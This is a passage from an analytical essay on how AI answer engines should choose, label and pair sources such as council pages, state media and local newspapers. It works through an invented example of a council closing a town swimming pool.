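US elections provide a stronger argument for official pages. States United, a nonprofit that works on elections, studied nearly 1,000 AI answers from late 2025 and early 2026 and complained of too few official links. ChatGPT mentioned the state's election website in 39.4% of its answers and Google's AI in 55.6%. The products made no factual errors in the 2026 round, which covered three states, but they omitted information. ChatGPT gave incomplete lists of candidates in primaries for governor 88.9% of the time, according to CyberScoop's *AI is getting better at election facts*. A link to the official list of candidates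 would have let voters find the missing names.

The same council web page can be a good source on local services and a much weaker one on the council's own failings. When refuse workers in Birmingham began an indefinite strike in March 2025, the city council's website was still the best place to learn which streets its trucks would reach that week. But it gave only one side's account of why collections were being missed. The workers' union, Unite, said that some of them stood to lose up to £8,000 a year, which the council disputed. An answer that used only the council's page would have given residents the correct collection day but left out the union's side of the dispute.

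Police websites need the same caution. On the night George Floyd died in May 2020, the Minneapolis police issued a statement headed "Man Dies After Medical Incident During Police Interaction". It did not mention that an officer had knelt on Floyd's neck, which the public learned from a bystander's video. Statements like this can mislead even when every sentence is true, and so could the Kremlin pages that Gemini cited on Vladimir Putin's years in office.

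Local newspapers may not be independent of officials either, because journalists have long relied on officials for much of their news. A short crime story may be a police statement with a new headline, and an engine then does better to cite the police. The newspaper is a more useful source when its reporters have attended the court case, spoken to residents or obtained a document the council did not want to publish.

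Reporting of that kind is expensive. The Manchester Evening News had 28 journalists working when a man attacked Heaton Park Synagogue in 2025. Its editor, Sarah Lester, complained at a parliamentary reception that its coverage appeared on page eight of Google, according to *Manchester Evening News editor says Google AI summaries hurt local journalism* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). Lester has a commercial interest in the argument, and one poor ranking may be an accident, but no official page could have replaced what those journalists learned at the scene.

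Local reporting may also affect how councils behave. One council official interviewed for the UK government's *Local news provision and local public service performance* said a long-established newspaper had "a massive, outsized influence" on the authority's behavior. The study's statistical analysis gave weaker support, perhaps because the number of outlets and their print sales are poor measures of influence. If the official is right, answer engines that take readers away from local papers could eventually make council pages less trustworthy, because fewer reporters would be checking them.

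### Exclusion, labels and a second source

Answer engines should exclude sites that misrepresent what they are. Readers lose nothing if an engine refuses to cite the Kalamazoo Beacon, because they can get the same claims from the candidate's own website, which is not disguised as a newspaper. But it would be absurd to exclude the websites of councils or police forces.

A blanket ban on state media would protect readers from some propaganda, but it would also hide what governments say, and in some places state reporters are the only ones present. The European Union banned the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik in March 2022, soon after Russia invaded Ukraine. It announced the ban publicly, gave its reasons and allowed challenges, and an EU court upheld the ban against RT's French channel that July. An AI company that quietly blocks an outlet offers none of these protections. FDD's milder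 proposal is that engines rank state-aligned media lower, especially when independent sources exist, and label them when they appear.

Labels warn readers about a source without removing it, but research on whether they work is mixed. Kevin Aslett and colleagues (2022) asked a random group of Americans to install NewsGuard's browser extension. On average, the extension did not improve the quality of the news they read or reduce their belief in false claims, though it may have helped the people who read the most unreliable sites. Jack Nassetta and Kimberly Gross (2020) found that a label about RT's government funding could counteract the effect of an RT video, but only if viewers noticed the label.

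These results suggest putting the label in the sentence rather than in an icon beside a link, where few people will look. In "According to the Alaska Navigator, which a Republican-aligned group publishes", the label adds five words. The label should also state a fact about ownership or control instead of a verdict such as "unreliable". For the BBC, "the UK's public broadcaster" is accurate and sufficient. An outlet can more easily correct a factual label if it is wrong, and using one would have prevented Twitter's dispute with NPR.

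Readers can learn from a label that a source has a stake, but they need an independent source to learn what it has left out. An answer engine should therefore find an independent source and use it in the same answer whenever a source is describing its own conduct or an opponent's. Routine official facts don't need a second source. In Birmingham, for example, the engine can cite the council alone for the bin collection day, but for the causes of the strike it should cite the council, the union and a reporter with no part in the dispute.

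When sources are paired, the second may only be a reprint of the council's press release. Pairing can also create false balance, so the engine should point out when a state outlet's claim is clearly false, as the chatbots did about the monastery. If no independent account exists, the engine should say that it found only the council's explanation.

An answer engine may also fail to find an independent account that exists. FDD cites a study by BuzzStream, a digital public relations firm, in which 71% of major news sites blocked AI systems from retrieving their pages for answers. Cost is another obstacle. In July, a typical fast answer on a free ChatGPT account involved one search query, and if that query returns the council's page, nothing prompts the engine to search further. To follow the pairing rule, an AI company would have to pay for a second query, worded to find reporting about the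 council rather than by it, whenever someone asks how well the council has done its job.

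## Proposed principles applied to one question

Pairing a council's explanation with independent reporting deals with one kind of source. Publishers, a press freedom group, a ratings company and academics have proposed broader principles. Some of these principles are for AI products. The rest are about older technology, but an answer engine could also follow them.

### The publishers' demands

In May 2025 the EBU and WAN-IFRA, the World Association of News Publishers, proposed five principles to AI companies. According to the EBU's *Media outlets worldwide join call for AI companies to help protect news* (2025), AI tools should use news only "with the authorization of the originator", and people should be able to see and reach the original source. The two organizations also want AI companies to fairly recognize the value of news, draw on many different outlets and agree on standards with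 publishers.

Only the demand for diversity bears on how much weight each outlet gets; consent concerns which outlets are admitted, and attribution concerns what is disclosed. The wording of the diversity principle has changed. Originally it was only a prediction that the plurality of the news media would benefit AI tools. By September 2025, in a World News Day article that Manila Bulletin published as *You deserve the truth, not AI's interpretation of it* (2025), the organizations wanted AI tools to "amplify pluralistic, independent, public interest journalism". In a later version, in FIPP's *Join the call for truth in AI with FACTS IN : FACTS OUT*, AI systems should "reflect the diversity of the global news ecosystem".

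Amplifying and reflecting are different rules. An engine that reflected the news industry would cite tabloids and partisan channels roughly in proportion to their size. To amplify public interest journalism, it would have to favor some publishers over others, and it would need a way to identify those publishers, which none of the three versions provides.

The most serious objection is that requiring consent works against requiring diversity. Wolters Kluwer's *The Media Pluralism Paradox*, an article on a legal blog, argues that pluralism means access to varied news, not profits for publishers. If publishers opt out, readers get a narrower range of news. Laws that strengthened publishers' rights have also earned them little. Google responded by closing Google News in Spain and requiring free licenses for excerpts in Germany.

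Wolters Kluwer prefers a duty to bargain, as in Australia's News Media Bargaining Code of 2021. Under the code, the government can require a platform to negotiate with publishers, and if the talks fail, an arbitrator picks one side's final offer. The threat alone led Google and Meta to sign deals, although Meta announced in 2024 that it would not renew its deals.

Defenders of consent can reply that it protects more than income. A right to refuse can keep an AI product from misquoting a broadcaster's reporters, even if it earns the broadcaster nothing. A country could also give publishers a right to bargain alongside the right to refuse. The UK has so far given them a right to refuse Google's AI features, through the CMA's rule of June 2026.

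The two demands still conflict when the only outlet with a story refuses access, and the EBU does not rank them. Consent should probably come first, because a publisher cannot undo an answer that has already misrepresented its work, while an engine can display a notice that an outlet is missing.

### A standard that software can read

Reporters Without Borders (RSF) created the Journalism Trust Initiative (JTI), which assesses how a news outlet is run rather than what it publishes. An outlet that joins must name its owners, list its revenue sources from largest to smallest, have a process for correcting errors and label software-generated text. If an owner or board member is active in a political party, the outlet must name the party.

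This is the information an engine needs for a factual label about ownership. But under the standard, publishing the answers in a form that software can read is optional (a "should") rather than mandatory (a "shall").

By December 2025, more than 2,400 outlets in 127 countries had taken part in the Journalism Trust Initiative (Nilsson-Julien, 2025, *Macron's plan to 'label' trustworthy media manipulated and taken out of context*). The initiative lists Microsoft's Bing among the products that already use its data. RSF and more than 190 outlets want other technology companies to use the data too and to make certified outlets more visible (Journalism Trust Initiative, *RSF and over 190 media outlets worldwide urge tech giants*).

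The idea caused a political row in France in November 2025, after President Emmanuel Macron suggested certifying trustworthy media and gave JTI as an example. Conservative politicians accused him of planning a "Ministry of Truth", and a petition against an "official truth" gathered more than 42,000 signatures. But Macron had said that the state must not decide what counts as information. Electron Libre's *Journalism Trust Initiative* criticises the idea more carefully, arguing that nobody can certify pluralism and that public policy should not treat a private benchmark as an objective standard.

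JTI's supporters reply that it is voluntary, that journalists helped write it, and that it does not judge individual articles. Its guidelines also forbid treating an outlet's absence from JTI as sufficient evidence that the outlet's journalism is untrustworthy.

That responds to the charge of censorship better than it responds to Electron Libre's objection. An answer limited to four sources can cite certified outlets more often only by citing others less, so RSF's campaign for visibility undermines the guideline. A small newspaper that never applied for certification would lose out as much as one that applied and failed. Engines would do better to use the facts that outlets disclose and give no bonus for the certificate itself.

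### A chatbot limited to rated sites

NewsGuard, which rates news sites, has built a chatbot, NewsGuard AI, that answers only from sources the company considers reliable. NewsGuard has rated more than 36,000 sources, and about 12,000 of them qualify. It excludes a site if the site promotes provably false claims, is run by "hostile foreign adversaries", or scores below 60 out of 100.

Like Wikipedia's ban on the Daily Mail, this rule excludes a site's true stories along with its false ones. It also relies on one company's judgment. Which governments count as hostile depends on where a person lives. NewsGuard can reply that it publishes its criteria, that 60 is a low minimum score, and that people who use its chatbot have chosen its rule.

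Those replies are good for a specialist news product, because its users can go elsewhere. They are weaker for a general answer engine, which often needs pages that are not news, such as a council's accounts or a court judgment.

### Four ideas of diversity

The EBU asks for diversity without explaining what kind. Helberger (2019), in *On the Democratic Role of News Recommenders*, argues that the right kind depends on what one thinks democracy requires of citizens. The article is about recommenders, software that picks news articles for each reader, but designers of answer engines face much the same choice.

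In the liberal model, people are free to decide what they want to know, and their main political task is to vote. A diverse selection offers them a choice of topics, sources and formats. Popular views can get more space, as long as nobody intentionally excludes other views. The media must still alert people to acute problems, a standard that the political scientist John Zaller compared to a burglar alarm.

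Under the participatory model, people should be politically active between elections too. They need enough background to take part, and news that covers the positions of all significant groups in society roughly in proportion. Editors may therefore show political news to someone who would rather read about sport.

In the deliberative model, people form their opinions by meeting arguments they disagree with, so the selection should give opposing views equal space, in a calm tone. Personal data can help, because software with a record of a reader's beliefs can find the best case against them. In Hagar's test, a memory that the user was a Republican shifted citations to the right, but a company could use the same memory to shift them to the left.

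Helberger also sketches a critical model, which gives extra prominence to marginalized people whom the other models might leave with little space.

The models lead to different judgments even about filter bubbles, in which software shows people only what already suits them. A deliberative democrat sees a threat to public debate. A liberal may see a way for an expert to learn more about a specialty, and a critical theorist may see a way for a minority group to gain the confidence to speak up.

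Helberger concludes that there is "no gold standard", which leaves the theory open to abuse by a company that chooses its sources for commercial reasons and then picks whichever model justifies them. The remedy is to make the company state its aim in advance, so that outsiders can test whether the product meets it. *Recommenders with a mission* (Vrijenhoek, Kaya and colleagues, 2020), which Helberger co-wrote, examines how to assess diversity in this way.

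Others think the list of models is too short. *Algorithmic News Diversity and Democratic Theory* argues that the debate rests on liberal and deliberative theories and mostly ignores agonism, which treats political conflict as a permanent and healthy part of democracy. An agonist would object if an engine merged two hostile positions into one reasonable-sounding summary.

### Why is the council closing the swimming pool?

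None of these proposals determines which particular pages to use. Neither do IPPR's proposed labels or the CMA's ranking rule, which mainly forbids Google from considering improper factors such as a publisher's contract. A worked example shows which pages an answer engine would choose under different rules.

The town, people and figures in this example are invented. A reader in a small English town asks an answer engine, "Why is the council closing the town's swimming pool?" The engine finds ten pages and can use only four of them.

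| Page | Contents |
|---|---|
| Council press release | The council's reasons: higher energy costs and a £2.4 million repair bill |
| Council budget papers | A £60,000 annual rise in energy costs, four years of cuts to maintenance, and £1.8 million expected from selling the site |
| Local newspaper's report | Interviews with swimmers, the council leader, and a former manager who says she warned about the roof in 2021 |
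| Three reprints of one agency story | An account of pools closing across the country, with a paragraph on this town taken from the press release |
| Party-linked site | A claim that the council wants the land for housing, and a link to an official register that lists two meetings between the council leader and a housebuilder |
| Reddit thread | Complaints about cold water and sudden closures, and an anonymous claim that the boiler had failed |
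| AI-written page | The press release in different words, with the wrong closing date |
| Broadcaster's interview | An admission by the councillor in charge of finance that the planned sale influenced the decision |

The broadcaster blocks the engine's crawler, so the engine cannot read the interview or select it under any rule. The engine's only record of the interview is the newspaper's mention of it.

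These are plausible choices under four sets of rules: search ranking by relevance and popularity, newsroom sourcing, a library's preference for varied viewpoints, and ratings like those of Wikipedia's editors.

| Rule set | Four sources chosen | What the answer would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance and popularity | Press release, two agency reprints, Reddit thread | The planned sale, the maintenance cuts, the manager's warning and the housebuilder meetings |
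| Newsroom sourcing | Budget papers, newspaper, press release, party-linked site | The closure of pools in other towns |
| Library balance | Press release, newspaper, party-linked site, Reddit thread | The budget figures, and the closures elsewhere |
| Wikipedia-style ratings | Newspaper, budget papers, one agency reprint, press release | The housebuilder meetings, and the complaints on Reddit |

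If sources are ranked by relevance and popularity, the press release does well because its title closely matches the question, and the reprints do well because they are on well-known sites with many links. Three of the four places therefore go to the council's account. Removing the duplicate might not help, because the AI-written page could take its place and would also repeat the press release.

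Real products would not all rank the pages this way. Grossman and colleagues found that Google's AI products were less likely than its ordinary search to retrieve government sites. ChatGPT, by contrast, relied heavily on council pages in Searchable's test of local questions.

A newsroom editor would start with the budget papers and the newspaper, which did its own interviews, and use the press release for the council's side. The party has a stake in the matter, so a careful reporter would treat its page as a tip and follow the link to the register to confirm the meetings, which an answer engine can also do.

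A librarian looking for variety would give one place each to the council, its opponents, the swimmers and the local press. The librarian would leave out the budget papers because the press release already represents the council. Choosing the papers instead would be defensible, but readers would then not see the council's argument in its own words.

Wikipedia's editors would treat the budget papers much like the filing in the Ohio case, and the newspaper much like the investigation. They would use the press release only for the council's stated reasons, and would normally reject both the party's page and the Reddit thread.

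The answers could all be accurate and still give readers very different impressions. If sources were chosen by relevance and popularity, the answer might be, "The pool is closing because energy costs have risen and the building needs £2.4 million of repairs." Under newsroom rules, it might continue, "The council has cut maintenance for four years, and its budget includes £1.8 million from selling the site. The opposition party's website mentions two meetings between the council leader and a housebuilder."

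Choosing a source does not guarantee that the answer uses it fairly. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) compared AI and ordinary search on 11,000 real queries and found that biases in the choice of sources grew when the products wrote their answers.

### Which disagreements concern facts

More evidence could settle some of the disagreements between the rule sets. Comparing the wording of the two reprints shows whether they count as separate sources, and the register shows whether the meetings took place.

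A reader can also check the council's explanation with simple arithmetic. Closing the pool avoids a £2.4 million repair bill and allows a £1.8 million sale, a total of £4.2 million. That equals 70 years of the £60,000 annual rise in energy costs. Energy is therefore a small part of the financial case, but a reader could discover this only under the two rule sets that select the budget papers.

The agency story matters because if councils elsewhere are closing similar pools on land that nobody wants to buy, the sale is less likely to be the real motive here. The newsroom selection leaves out this evidence, so it may be unfair to the council.

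Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same facts. Helberger's four models suggest different uses for the last place in the answer. Under the liberal model, it might go to whatever the reader wants next, such as a list of other pools nearby. Under the participatory model, it could go to the parties' positions and the date of the next council meeting, and under the deliberative model, to the best argument against the reader's existing view. Under the critical model, it would go to the swimmers who have no car and cannot reach another pool. No audit can decide between these uses, and *Answer Bubbles* notes that its measures of coverage do not show whether a source deserved more or less space.

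The dispute over the party-linked site involves both facts and values. Let p be the chance that a claim on the site is true, B the benefit of passing on a true claim, and H the harm of passing on a false one. Including the claim is worthwhile if:

p × B > (1 − p) × H, or p > H ÷ (B + H)

Suppose two editors agree that the site is right 70% of the time. One thinks a false claim does as much harm as a true one does good, so the threshold is 50% and the claim goes in. The other thinks a false claim does three times as much harm, so the threshold is 75% and the claim stays out.

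The editors could check a sample of the site's stories to see whether 70% is the right figure, but they would still have to decide how to compare the harm with the benefit. A clear label might still lead them to agree. If naming the party halved the harm of a false claim, the stricter editor's threshold would fall to 60%, and both would include it.

### If the question is about opening hours

Now suppose the reader asks, "When does the pool open on Saturday?" The best source is the council's current timetable, which is not among the ten pages, so the engine has to search again. A reporter would want the timetable because it is the original document, and a librarian because it is up to date. Wikipedia's editors would accept it for a routine fact, and an ordinary search engine would probably rank it near the top. One citation is enough, as with bin collection days, because the political parties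 don't disagree about the pool's opening hours.

A page's date matters more than its publisher's reputation, particularly when the pool is about to close. If a swimmer wrote on Reddit this morning that the boiler had broken and staff had locked the doors, that post may be better evidence than last month's timetable. The engine should give the official hours and mention the post as unconfirmed.

An engine can tell the two kinds of question apart by checking whether the source would lose anything if the answer were different. The council gains nothing by publishing the wrong hours, but it may lose a good deal if voters think it neglected the pool and then sold the land. "Why has the council cut the pool's opening hours?" is worded much like a question about what the hours are, but the engine needs the newspaper and the budget papers to answer it.

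Engines will sometimes misjudge whether a question is routine or disputed. An engine that is unsure should search further, because an unnecessary search wastes only a few seconds, while treating a disputed question as routine leaves the reader with the press release.
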